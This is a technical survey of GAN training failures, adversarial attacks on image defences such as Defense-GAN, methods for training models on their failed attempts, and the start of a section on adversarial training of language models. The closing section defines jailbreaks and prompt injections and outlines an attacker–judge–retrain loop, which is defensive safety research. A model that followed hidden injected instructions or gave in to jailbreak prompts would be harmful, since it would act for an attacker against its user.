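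To test this, they trained a GAN for 1, 10 or 25 epochs, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations, even against the generator trained for 25 epochs, whose samples looked remarkably good. Under the original loss, the generator's gradient shrank by as much as five orders of magnitude within 4,000 iterations. It is therefore hard to train a discriminator enough to give the generator accurate gradients without making those gradients nearly vanish.

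The non-saturating loss has the opposite problem. In the same experiment, the gradients grew quickly and became noisier as the discriminator improved, and updates based on them made the samples worse. Arjovsky and Bottou also prove that, with the best discriminator, this loss moves the generator in the direction that lowers

KL(q‖p) − 2 · JSD(p, q).

The KL term heavily penalises samples that look unlike the data but barely penalises leaving out some kinds of image. The JSD term has the wrong sign, so it pushes the two distributions apart. This fits the common experience that GANs make good-looking samples with too little variety.

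### The Wasserstein loss

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) replaces the JSD with the Wasserstein distance, which takes account of how far apart the images are. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. In the paper's example of two parallel lines a distance θ apart, the Wasserstein distance is θ, so it shrinks smoothly as the lines approach each other, while the JSD stays at log 2 until they meet. In the example of cats and dogs, 40% of the probability has to move, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.4 times the distance between a cat and a dog.

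A network called a critic takes the discriminator's place. It returns a score f of any size instead of a probability, and training adjusts it to raise

E[ f(x) ] − E[ f(G(z)) ].

The maximum of this expression is the Wasserstein distance, as long as the critic f's outputs for any two inputs differ by no more than the distance between those inputs. Arjovsky and colleagues clip every critic weight to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each update. This limits the slope of f to some constant, so the maximum is a multiple of the Wasserstein distance. They update the critic five times for each generator update.

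In the "Wasserstein GAN" experiments, a well-trained critic still gave clean gradients where an ordinary discriminator gave almost none. The estimated distance between the real and generated distributions also tracked sample quality, so developers can plot it to monitor training.

*Wasserstein GAN* (2017) limits the critic's slope by clipping its weights to a fixed range, but calls this "a clearly terrible way" to do it. A wide range makes the critic slow to train, and a narrow one can bring back the problem of vanishing gradients. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) replaces clipping with a penalty that keeps the length of the critic's gradient close to 1.

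### Training that circles

A useful gradient doesn't guarantee that training converges. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) shows this with a two-parameter GAN. Every real data point is 0 and every generated sample is θ. The discriminator gives each point x a "fake" score of ψ · x, where ψ is the slope.

Suppose training starts at θ = 1 and ψ = 0. Because the fakes lie to the right of the real data, the discriminator's slope rises, which pushes θ down towards 0. With very small steps, θ² + ψ² stays constant, so the slope is steepest, at ψ = 1, when the generator reaches the correct answer, θ = 0. The generator then overshoots to negative values, the slope reverses, and θ and ψ keep circling the point (0, 0) forever. With larger steps, updating both networks at once makes them spiral outwards at any learning rate, while alternating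 updates keep them at a roughly constant distance from that point.

The remedy is to penalise the discriminator's slope. The R1 penalty is

(γ/2) · E[ ‖∇ₓD(x)‖² ],

averaged over real images, and R2 is the same average over generated ones. D here is the discriminator's score before conversion into a probability, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-parameter GAN, the R1 penalty is γψ²/2. It pulls the slope back to zero, so the generator can stop when it reaches the data.

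Mescheder and colleagues prove that either penalty makes training converge if it starts close enough to the equilibrium. They also prove that the Wasserstein GAN, with a fixed number of critic updates per generator update, doesn't always converge. The later version with a gradient penalty has the same weakness, because pulling the length of the critic's gradient towards 1 leaves the critic with a slope when the generator already matches the data.

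The guarantee does not cover training that starts far from equilibrium, as all real training does. When Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues tried R1 alone in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025), training diverged early, and varying γ from 0.1 to 100 did not help. The discriminator's gradient on generated samples exploded each time. Using R1 and R2 together kept training stable. Huang and colleagues suggest that a powerful discriminator can satisfy a penalty on real images by memorising them, while remaining unstable on generated ones.

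### Mode collapse

Mode collapse is a generator's failure to produce more than a few kinds of output. It can happen in the example of cats and dogs if the discriminator stays fixed at 0.357 for cats and 0.833 for dogs while the generator trains to completion. The generator's best response is to make only dogs. The discriminator's best response to that is to give every cat a probability of 1 and every dog 1/3, after which the generator does best by making only cats.

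Goodfellow and colleagues warn against training the generator too much between discriminator updates. The generator can also keep returning to earlier kinds of fakes because the discriminator forgets how to reject them, a case of catastrophic forgetting.

Arjovsky and colleagues argue that training a Wasserstein critic to its optimum makes mode collapse impossible, because the generator collapses in response to a fixed critic. In practice, training stops well short of the optimum. Each image in the StackedMNIST test set combines three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 equally common kinds of image. The Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty produced 959 of these kinds, while DCGAN, an early GAN, produced 99.

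Huang and colleagues trace the problem to the way the usual loss treats real and generated images separately. If one boundary separates all the fakes from all the real images, the generator can lower its loss by moving every fake just across it, wherever that is easiest. They use a relativistic loss, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau had introduced earlier. It scores each fake against a real image:

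E[ log σ( s(x) − s(G(z)) ) ]

Given pairs of real and fake images, the discriminator learns to raise the real image's score relative to the fake's, and the generator learns to lower it. Comparing pairs in effect places a boundary near every real image, so the generator can no longer succeed by moving all the fakes to one place.

Their StackedMNIST test separates the effects of the loss from those of the penalties. With both the R1 and R2 penalties, the usual loss gave stable training, but the generator produced only 693 of the 1,000 kinds of image. With the relativistic loss and the same penalties, it produced all 1,000. With R1 alone, training diverged with both losses. A generator can therefore train stably and still lack variety, so developers have to check for both.

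### How to notice a failing run

A discriminator loss that falls to zero means the discriminator has become too good, and the generator's samples soon get worse. Exploding gradients on generated samples are a warning of divergence. Samples that keep changing from one kind to another suggest cycling. None of these checks reliably detects a stable generator that leaves out some kinds of image.

Severe mode collapse is easy to see in a grid of samples because the same few images keep appearing, but partial collapse is harder to see. If the kinds of images in the data are known, a developer can classify several thousand samples and count how often each kind occurs, as Huang and colleagues do on StackedMNIST. Otherwise, the usual measure is recall, roughly the share of real images that resemble something the generator can produce.

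The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower for better images, can improve even when the images become less varied. On CIFAR-10, a GAN called StyleGAN-XL had a slightly better FID than Huang and colleagues' network (1.85 versus 1.96) but lower recall, a measure of variety (0.47 versus 0.57). StyleGAN-XL's discriminator uses a classifier trained on ImageNet. FID relies on such a classifier too, so using one in the discriminator can improve the score without making the images look better to people.

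### GANs since 2025

R3GAN, the network that Huang and colleagues built with their new loss, is a good starting point for a developer training a GAN from scratch. They began with StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN, which had an FID of 7.52 on photographs of faces. Removing its many special-purpose tricks worsened the FID to 12.46. The new loss improved it to 11.65, and modern network layers improved it to 7.05. Most of the gain came from the layers, although Huang and colleagues say the loss made training stable enough to change them.

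With longer training, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 on these faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. On small ImageNet images, it scored 2.09 with one pass through the network, while the diffusion model EDM scored 2.23 with 79 passes. Its recall was slightly lower than many diffusion models' (0.59 against about 0.63). Huang and colleagues did not test it on large ImageNet images or on generating images from text.

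Other developers use a discriminator to speed up a model that they trained in another way. Diffusion models produce good images and videos but need many steps for each one. In *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025) turn a diffusion model into a generator that needs only one step:

1. They train a copy of the diffusion model to imitate the result of many steps in one. Its output is blurry, but starting the adversarial training directly from the diffusion model makes it collapse.
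2. They build the discriminator from the original diffusion model, adding layers that return a score. Each network has 8 billion parameters.
3. They train the two against each other on real images for 350 generator updates, keeping a running average of the generator's weights and stopping before quality declines.
4. They start a new discriminator and train on two-second videos for another 300 updates.

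The R1 penalty requires computing the gradient of a gradient, which the software for training very large networks did not support. Lin and colleagues instead add a little random noise to each real image or video and penalise the squared change that this causes in the discriminator's score. Without this penalty, the discriminator's loss quickly fell to zero and the generator produced solid blocks of colour.

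People then compared the one-step results with those of the original model using 25 steps. On the visual quality of images, the share of comparisons favouring the one-step version exceeded the share against it by 37.2 percentage points. The one-step version trailed by 13.1 points on structure, meaning the correctness of objects and bodies, and by 8.1 on matching the text. For videos, it led by only 10.4 points on visual quality and trailed by 38.5 on structure.

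Lin and colleagues attribute the better visual quality to training on real data rather than the diffusion model's output, which often looks overexposed. They suspect the structural errors occur because a one-step generator lacks the capacity to switch sharply between kinds of image. As its random input changes gradually, it produces malformed images that mix one kind with another.

*Autoregressive Adversarial Post-Training for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation* (2025) extends this method to video generated one frame at a time. During training, the generator continues from its own earlier frames, as it will in use, and the discriminator scores all the frames together. The generator can therefore learn from errors that build up over a video, which would not appear if every frame followed a real one. *One-Forcing* (2026) lists two further methods from 2026 that use adversarial losses to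 produce video in one or a few steps. Adversarial training is now used as a final training stage for diffusion models as well as an alternative to them.

### A GAN is not robust by default

Training a GAN adversarially does not by itself make either network robust. The discriminator trains only on real images and the generator's current samples, and V does not measure how either network responds to the worst small change to its input. The R1 penalty makes the discriminator flatter around real images on average, but a small change in the worst direction can still make it fail.

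The generator can even learn to exploit its own discriminator's errors. Arjovsky and Bottou discuss adding noise to the discriminator's inputs, which spreads out the two thin surfaces so that they overlap. If the generator's updates then use samples without noise, the generator can exploit errors that lie exactly on its own surface, which the discriminator's training effectively ignores. The generator's loss falls while its samples become meaningless. Adding noise during the generator's updates too solves this problem.

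### Defense-GAN and its defeat

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, use a generator to clean attacked images before a classifier receives them. They first train a GAN on unaltered images, without labels. The program then does the following for each image x that arrives:

1. It draws R random lists of numbers z.
2. From each one, it takes L gradient steps to reduce ‖G(z) − x‖², the squared distance between the generated image and x.
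3. It gives the classifier the closest generated image instead of x.

The generator has learned to produce only clean images, so the closest one should leave out the attacker's change. Samangouei and colleagues mostly used R = 10 and L = 200. They tested the defence on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, using the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.3. The white-box attacker also knew how the defence worked, and the black-box attacker built the attack on a substitute network. For one of their classifiers, accuracy was:

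| Data | White-box, no defence | White-box, Defense-GAN | Black-box, Defense-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 21.7% | 98.8% | 91.4% to 93.1% |
| Clothing | 10.2% | 87.9% | 47.9% to 58.6% |

These results should have raised suspicion because the white-box attack did much less damage than the black-box attack, a typical sign of gradient masking. An attacker with full knowledge of the model can always ignore that knowledge and use the black-box attack, so the white-box attack should do at least as much damage.

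Samangouei and colleagues presented it as a strength that gradients are difficult to compute through the L steps. Under the white-box attack, accuracy on digits rose from 94.7% with 25 steps to 98.8% with 200. Under a black-box attack, too many steps lowered accuracy, because the generated image began to reproduce the attacker's change. More steps therefore seem to have hidden the gradient better without removing more of the attack.

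*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports two adaptive attacks (attacks designed with knowledge of the defence) on Defense-GAN. The first searches for an image close to the original that the generator can produce and the classifier gets wrong. Such images exist, and even a perfect version of Defense-GAN would pass them to the classifier unchanged, so the idea behind the defence fails.

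The real Defense-GAN resisted this attack only because its gradient steps do not find the closest image exactly. The second attack runs the real cleaning procedure but uses a simple approximation to compute the gradient. It succeeded 45% of the time on handwritten digits, leaving accuracy at 55%.

In a later version of *The Robust Manifold Defense*, Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) reported a stronger attack. They search over z for a generated image that is within the perturbation budget of the original and that the classifier gets wrong on average after small random changes. Averaging over these changes helps the attack work despite the inexact cleaning. Accuracy fell to 3% with the same settings and perturbation budget, and to 5% with the settings that Samangouei and colleagues had recommended. The first published accuracy for a defence like this can therefore be almost worthless as a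 measure of robustness, even when its developers have tested white-box attacks.

### Using a generator to find attacks

Jalal and colleagues then used the generator to find training examples. Their attack searches for two lists of random numbers, z and z′, whose images look alike but receive very different outputs from the classifier C:

max over z, z′ of L( C(G(z)), C(G(z′)) ), with ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2η + 2ε

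Here ε is the perturbation budget and η is the greatest distance from a real image to the nearest one the generator can produce. The limit follows from adding up distances. A real image is within η of some generated image. Its attacked version is within ε of the real image, so the generated image nearest the attacked version is at most η + ε from it. These two generated images are therefore at most 2(η + ε) apart. If the classifier treats all generated pairs within this distance alike, it should also treat the real image and its attacked version alike.

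Like the second term of TRADES, this search compares two outputs and needs no label. It can also find failures far from any training image. The update lowers both the loss on the worst pairs and the ordinary loss on labelled images. Combined with standard adversarial training, the method reached 96.26% robust accuracy on handwritten digits under attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, compared with 91.88% for TRADES.

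The method depends on a good generator. If the generator misses some kinds of image, η is large for them, and the classifier has to treat images that may belong to different classes as if they were alike. If the developer keeps η small anyway, training leaves those kinds of image unprotected. Handwritten digits are among the easiest images to generate, so the gain may not carry over to ordinary photographs.

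A developer can also train a generator to produce the attacks. *Generative Models for Security* (2021), a survey, describes a method in which the classifier takes the discriminator's place and trains on the generator's adversarial examples. Unlike an ordinary discriminator, the classifier learns to label attacked images correctly instead of detecting fakes, and it is the network the developer wants to keep. The survey reports that this training makes the classifier more robust.

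Once trained, such a generator can produce an attack in one pass, whereas PGD needs several steps for each image. But like any other generator, it can suffer mode collapse and keep producing the same few attacks. The classifier then learns to resist those attacks but remains vulnerable to others. A developer who trains this way should therefore also test the classifier with PGD, run separately on each image.

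## Turning failed attempts into training data

Even without an attacker, a network gets some of its ordinary training examples wrong, and a language model answers some questions incorrectly. An attacked photograph keeps its original label, so the developer knows what the network should have answered, but when a model gets a maths question wrong, the developer may know only that the answer is wrong.

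### Giving failures more weight

When the right answers are known, a developer can simply make the failures count for more. In the method of Nam and colleagues, a network that relies on shortcuts, such as the water around boats, trains alongside the one the developer keeps. Each image counts towards the second network's training with the weight

W = L_B / (L_B + L_D),

where L_B is the loss of the biased network on that image and L_D is the loss of the network to be kept. A boat on a trailer might have an L_B of 2.0 and an L_D of 0.5, which gives a weight of 0.8. A boat on water might have losses of 0.05 and 0.45, which gives 0.1. The boat on the trailer then counts eight times as much.

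The biased network trains with the loss

(1 − p^q) / q,

where p is the probability it gives to the correct class and q is a constant between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the usual classification gradient multiplied by p^q. If q is 0.5, an image with p = 0.81 keeps 90% of its gradient and an image with p = 0.04 keeps only 20%. The network therefore concentrates on images it already finds easy, and these are mostly images where the shortcut works.

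The method relies on networks learning shortcuts first. Nam and colleagues trained a network to recognise digits whose colour indicated the correct answer in 99% of the training images. It was 50.3% accurate on a test set without this correlation, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on unbiased images. A network trained to recognise the colours instead lost almost no accuracy, although the correlation was just as strong. A misleading feature seems to do harm only when it is easier to learn than the intended one.

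On the same coloured digits, reweighting raised accuracy from 50.3% to 74.0%. Group DRO, which requires a colour label for every training digit, reached 71.3%. On photographs of celebrities, where gender correlates with hair colour, reweighting raised accuracy at recognising hair colour from 70.3% to 84.2%, about one percentage point below Group DRO. Reweighting needs no labels for the misleading feature, but it needs some exceptions in the data, such as boats on trailers, because otherwise there are no examples to give more weight to.

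Reweighting works much less well when the first network is not biased enough. When Nam and colleagues trained that network with the ordinary loss, final accuracy on the digits was 49.9%, no better than without reweighting. The first network had partly learned to recognise digits, so it no longer failed reliably on the exceptions. If L_B for the boat on the trailer falls from 2.0 to 0.5, that example's weight falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

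Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, found that even with the special loss, the first network is not biased enough, because it still trains on the exceptions. They tested the method on photographs of faces, with age as the target and gender as the misleading feature. When 5% of the training images were exceptions, reweighting gave 79.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for ordinary training.

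To fix this, they remove likely exceptions from the first network's training data. They briefly train five networks with the special loss and keep an image only if at least three of them give the correct class a probability of 99% or more. The second network still trains on all the images. This raised accuracy on the faces from 79.8% to 85.5%, and from 69.2% to 75.1% when only 1% of the images were exceptions. These figures are the best test accuracies from each run, so they are somewhat too high for every method, but the comparison between methods is still useful.

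Removing too many images also hurts accuracy. In a test where they knew which images were exceptions, Lee and colleagues removed 80% of the exceptions from the first network's data, and final accuracy on the faces rose from 62.1% to 79.4%. When they also removed 80% of the other images, accuracy fell to 69.1%, because the first network no longer had enough data to learn the shortcut well.

### Hard negatives

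Contrastive learning can turn failures into training data without labels. An encoder fails when it gives similar embeddings to two images that should not match, and each image is then a hard negative for the other.

The usual contrastive loss already gives hard negatives more weight. The gradient that lowers the similarity between an image and a non-match is proportional to exp(similarity/τ). With τ at 0.5, a non-match with a similarity of 0.8 gets about five times the weight of one with a similarity of 0, and with τ at 0.1 it gets about 3,000 times the weight. A developer can therefore emphasise hard negatives by lowering τ, or by filling each batch with images that the encoder finds similar.

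However, some of these failures are false negatives, images of the same class that should have similar embeddings. Their share is highest among the most similar non-matches and grows as the encoder improves. Emphasising hard negatives therefore also emphasises false negatives, unless the developer corrects for them as Yu and colleagues do.

### Learning from wrong answers

Language models can produce their own training data. In rejection fine-tuning, a model answers each question several times, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the correct ones and discards the wrong ones.

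Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, use the wrong answers too. Their method is negative-aware fine-tuning. Let π_old be the probability that the current model gives a particular answer to a question, and let r be the share of its answers to that question that are correct. Let π+ be the probability of the same answer among the correct answers only, and π− its probability among the wrong ones. Every answer is either correct or wrong, so

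r · π+ + (1 − r) · π− = π_old.

The goal is a model that follows π+, which means it gives only the correct answers. Rearranging the equation gives

π− = (π_old − r · π+) / (1 − r).

The program treats the model in training as π+ and calculates π− from this formula. It then adjusts the model to make the observed wrong answers more probable under π−. Since π_old and r are fixed, this requires making the model less likely to give those answers.

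Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 12% of the time. Training starts from a copy of the old model, so π+ for this wrong answer is 0.12, and the formula gives a π− of (0.12 − 0.4 × 0.12)/0.6, which is also 0.12. But this answer makes up 0.12/0.6, or 20%, of the wrong answers. Training therefore pushes π− up towards 0.20, which it reaches when π+ is zero.

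The loss for this answer is −log(π−/π_old), which falls from 0 to a minimum of about −0.51. If a developer instead trained the model to minimise the log-probability of wrong answers, the loss would have no minimum, and training could keep lowering the answer's probability long after it had become negligible.

Chen and colleagues also give more weight to hard questions. With one choice of weights, the first update after each round of answers is identical to that of GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method that scores each answer relative to others for the same question. On a question that the model gets right 10% of the time, a correct answer then has a weight of 3 and a wrong one a weight of 1/3. On a question it gets right 90% of the time, these weights are reversed. The model therefore learns much more from a failure on a question it usually gets right than from one on a question it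 nearly always gets wrong. The program skips any question for which all the answers are wrong.

They trained two models on about 17,000 maths questions, using the correct final answers but no worked solutions. These are the average scores on six benchmarks:

| Training | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 29.6% |
| Correct answers only | 48.3% | 52.8% |
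| Negative-aware fine-tuning | 51.7% | 59.2% |
| DAPO, an improved version of GRPO | 51.2% | 59.9% |

Correct answers alone provided about 80% of the gain in both models. Adding the wrong ones contributed 3.4 points in the smaller model and 6.4 in the larger. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models benefit more from their mistakes, but two models are not much evidence, especially as the smaller one had already received extra training in maths.

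The method limits the penalty on a wrong answer that is becoming more likely. When Chen and colleagues relaxed this limit, allowing stronger penalties, performance got worse.

### A data set of failures

Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025), in *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, train only on questions where the model has failed:

1. The model answers each question up to 64 times, and the program keeps the questions with failed attempts.
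2. The model writes a short explanation of what went wrong.
3. It tries again with the explanation in its context.
4. If the second attempt succeeds, GRPO rewards the words of the explanation. It doesn't reward the answer itself.

The method aims to teach the model to analyse mistakes in general instead of memorising solutions. The researchers tested it on two tasks. In one, the model had to call the right software function with the right inputs, and a program compared the model's output with a labelled answer. In the other, the model had to combine a few given numbers into an equation that equals a target, which a program can check without a labelled answer.

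A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at calling functions rose from 66.4% to 72.2% on the first attempt, even though training never rewarded a first attempt. With a second attempt, it reached 77.3%, slightly above the 76.6% of a model ten times its size without this training. On the equations, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's first-attempt accuracy rose from 6.0% to 34.9%.

Bensal and colleagues did not compare their method with rewarding correct answers directly, so the gains may have little to do with the explanations. Second-attempt scores are also hard to interpret, because a model that simply tries again will sometimes succeed by chance.

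Training only on failures was a way to save time. The method does nothing when a first attempt succeeds, so leaving out successes should not change what the model learns. One model needed fewer than 2,000 questions. Training on such a narrow set could have damaged other abilities, but most scores on four general benchmarks changed by less than a point, and the largest loss was 2.1 points. The method requires some initial ability, and one 3-billion-parameter model could not learn to correct its function calls.

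### Plausible wrong answers

Some wrong answers are obviously bad, and a model can learn to avoid them without getting better at reasoning. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model to write convincing wrong answers. This model gets the highest reward when its final answer is wrong, its format is correct and two other models rate its reasoning highly.

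They then use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. The preferred answers are the model's own correct ones, and the rejected answers are the convincing wrong ones. For comparison, they repeated this with ordinary wrong answers that they had sampled and checked. All the models had already had reinforcement learning. These are the averages of their scores on seven benchmarks:

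| Model | No further training | Ordinary wrong answers | Plausible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 45.1% | 44.4% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 36.7% | 32.3% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 28.0% | 27.4% | 28.3% |

(The paper prints lower averages because it divides the sum of the seven scores by eight.)

Training on plausible wrong answers worked better than training on ordinary ones with every model. But the gain over no further training was only 0.3 to 0.6 points, which could be noise and is well below the 2.03% in the paper's abstract. The harm from ordinary wrong answers is also uncertain, since with Llama it came entirely from one benchmark of science questions.

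The ordinary wrong answers mostly had faulty logic, while the plausible ones more often applied a false fact or theorem within an otherwise coherent argument. Di and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Hamdan and Yuret, who found that models learned much more from near misses than from random wrong answers. The general idea of training on near misses is therefore better supported than this particular way of producing them.

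### When every attempt fails

GRPO and similar methods learn from differences between attempts at the same problem. If eight attempts all get a reward of 0, none is better than average and the model learns nothing. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (Sarch, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with questions about tiny details in large images. The models could zoom in on parts of an image, but often stopped searching or guessed after a few tries. Early in training, one model failed every attempt on 38% of the training questions.

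When an answer is wrong, the program removes it and the reasoning just before it, but keeps the record of where the model has already looked. It then inserts a sentence about needing to inspect a different region and forces the model to zoom again. This repeats until the model succeeds or runs out of budget. The share of questions on which every attempt failed dropped from 38% to 23%.

The program also keeps each removed answer as a separate failed attempt. The total loss is

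L = L(τ) + β · Σ L(b) + λ · L(evaluator),

where τ is the complete search, each b is a failed attempt, and β and λ are constants. The second term applies only to the wrong answer and the reasoning that led to it. It leaves out the earlier steps, which the failed attempt shares with a search that may have succeeded later. The third term trains the model to judge whether to accept an answer or keep looking, because in use there is no known answer to check against.

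If one of eight searches succeeds and correctness is the only reward, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The successful search scores (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or about 2.6, and each failed attempt scores about −0.4. Only complete searches count toward the average, so a search with many failed attempts doesn't distort it.

The method reached 66.0% accuracy on the hardest test questions, compared with 50.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning. A smaller model improved from 27.4% to 40.6%. These gains come from the whole method, so they don't show how much the loss on failed attempts contributes, and forcing the model to keep looking may matter more.

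### Failures that encourage repetition

An agent built on a language model usually keeps a record of its actions. If it calls a tool incorrectly, the program running it adds the call and the error message to the record, on the assumption that the model will avoid the same mistake. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found the opposite in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

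Gumaan measured how likely each model was to write the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls, then rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1. The failed call's average share rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after the model had read about it. The share rose in all six models, reaching 0.88 in the smallest.

The models were mostly copying. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the call had been recorded, 83% of the effect remained. More detailed error messages made almost no difference.

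In a second test, a model with half a billion parameters attempted 24 office tasks under several conditions:

| What happens after a failure | Failed actions that repeat an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| The record keeps the call and the error | 31% | 42% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| A short description replaces the call | 16% | 33% |
| The program deletes the failed step | 80% | 33% |
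| The record keeps the call, but the program blocks exact repeats | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the failed step caused the most repetition. It put the model back in exactly the same situation, and because the model always chose its most likely output, it made the same choice again. Some randomness in its choices would reduce the repetition.

Blocking repeated calls didn't change the number of solved tasks, because the model made different mistakes instead. Telling the model not to repeat calls raised its success rate but had no clear effect on repetition, and Gumaan doesn't try to explain this result. The success rates are rough because they come from one model and 24 tasks.

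The effect was weaker in the larger models of each family, and Gumaan did not test models above 1.7 billion parameters. Much larger models may well learn from their error messages, so these results are mainly a warning for people who build agents on small models.

Training a model to imitate complete records of agents at work also trains it to write the failed calls. Leaving the words of those calls out of the loss is safer, because the model then learns only from what the agent did next.

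### Training a model to fall back safely

When a model is likely to fail at a task, it is sometimes better not to try. But if only success earns a reward, guessing is always at least as good as giving up. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a third outcome, a safe fallback such as saying "I don't know" or undoing changes to a database. Success earns 1, an error earns 0, and the fallback earns a value c in between, so an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above c.

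Ordinary reinforcement learning works badly with this reward. Arora and colleagues trained a small network to find its way through mazes, with an easily reached safe square as the fallback. When c was 0.3 or more, the network soon went to the safe square every time. Early in training it rarely solved a maze, so the fallback was the better choice. But once it always chose the fallback, it no longer produced the successes it needed to learn from. When c was 0.1, the network stopped using the fallback.

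Their method, GracefulRL, maximises

(1 − c) · log(probability of success) + c · log(1 − probability of error).

The first logarithm falls steeply as success becomes rare, which gives each rare success a large weight. For example, suppose c is 0.4 and 16 attempts produce one success and 15 fallbacks. Under the ordinary reward, the success is worth 2.5 times as much as a fallback (1 against 0.4). Under GracefulRL, ignoring a small smoothing constant, the success gets 0.6/1 + 0.4/16 = 0.625 and each fallback gets 0.4/16 = 0.025, so the success is worth 25 times as much. However, if all 16 attempts are fallbacks, they score the same and the model still learns nothing. Larger groups of attempts make this less likely, and they improved results in the mazes.

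Arora and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths questions, with instructions on how cautious to be. On problems from a difficult competition, the most cautious instruction reduced errors from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Under that instruction, the model declined to answer almost three-quarters of the problems. About two-thirds of the answers it gave were correct, compared with about a fifth under the boldest instruction.

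In the game Minesweeper, the fallback was to avoid the mines without finishing the board. Compared with training that rewarded only success, GracefulRL with c set to 0.5 raised the success rate from 67.4% to 77.4% and reduced errors from 17.0% to 6.0%. Arora and colleagues suggest that safer play left the model in positions from which it could still win. But with c set to 0.25, the success rate was slightly lower than without a fallback, so the gain may depend on choosing c well.

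The method uses no labels for which problems are too hard, but it needs a program that can distinguish success, fallback and error. Arora and colleagues did not test it on coding agents or other long tasks, where a safe fallback may be hard to define.

### When failures are worth keeping

A developer first needs a reliable way to check whether an attempt failed. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers but never accepts a wrong one. On a question that the model gets right 90% of the time, it rejects the 10% of answers that are wrong and another 4.5% that are correct, so almost a third of the recorded failures are correct answers. On a question that the model gets right 20% of the time, only about 1% of the recorded failures are correct answers. GRPO and negative-aware fine-tuning give failures the most weight on easy questions, where a recorded failure is most likely to be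 a correct answer.

Di and colleagues trained a model to reject wrong answers, which raised its average on five maths benchmarks from 33.3% to 34.5%. When they dropped the requirement that rejected answers be wrong, so that correct ones could be included, training instead lowered the average to 27.0%.

Near misses are the most promising failures to keep, but they need the most careful checking because an almost-right answer is easy to misjudge. Similarly, in contrastive learning, the non-matches most similar to an example are the most likely to belong to its class. Ordinary failed attempts, like the failures that an attacking model finds, can be near-duplicates, so a developer can discard the repeats and focus on checking the rest.

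Successes should stay in the training data alongside the failures. They provided most of the gain in negative-aware fine-tuning, and replaying them can help a model keep what it could already do. An exception is the larger of the two agents mentioned earlier, which learned well from failed runs alone. If a model has never solved a problem, a developer using one of these reinforcement learning methods should first try to get one success, for example by letting the model continue from a failed attempt.

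## Adversarial training of language models

A language model learns from unlabelled text by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The two main attacks on the finished model are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer a request it would normally refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in something the model reads for its user, such as an email, to make the model do what the attacker wants instead of what the user asked.

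### What changes with text

An attacker can raise a pixel value by 1/255 but can't change a token by a small amount, so PGD doesn't work directly on text. A common substitute, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to choose candidate token swaps and then tests them, which is slow. Text also has no natural perturbation budget, because adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

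Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, explain why safety training does not need to limit how much an attacker changes the input. An attacked photograph has to stay close to the original so that its label remains correct, but a harmful answer is a failure whatever prompt produced it, so the attacker may rewrite the prompt completely.

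Something still has to recognise a harmful answer, and this is usually another language model, called a judge. In StrongREJECT, a common scoring method, the judge decides whether the model refused (r is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't). It also rates the answer from 1 to 5 for how convincing (c) and how specific (s) it is. The score is

(1 − r) · (c + s − 2) / 8.

A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer with the lowest rating on both scales. An answer rated 4 and 3 scores 0.625. Hu and colleagues count an attack as successful if it scores above 0.5.

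Where a fixed rule exists, it is more reliable than a judge. For example, a program can check whether a model has sent a password to an attacker's address. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) study models that score texts, such as those that rank search results. An attack succeeds if, for example, an irrelevant text outscores a relevant one. They report that training against one kind of attack often fails to protect against others, and that combining several kinds of training works better. They also found that a model can look more robust than it is when the attack gets too few steps.

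### The training loop

Most of the methods below follow some version of this loop:

1. An attacker, which may be a gradient search or another language model, proposes prompts for a list of harmful requests.
2. The model answers them.
3. The judge or rule marks the failures.
4. The developer obtains a good answer for each failure. For a jailbreak, this is a refusal. For a prompt injection, it is an answer that does what the user asked and ignores the hidden instruction.
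5. The developer trains the model on these answers, together with harmless requests and helpful answers to them.
6. The attacker starts again on the updated model.

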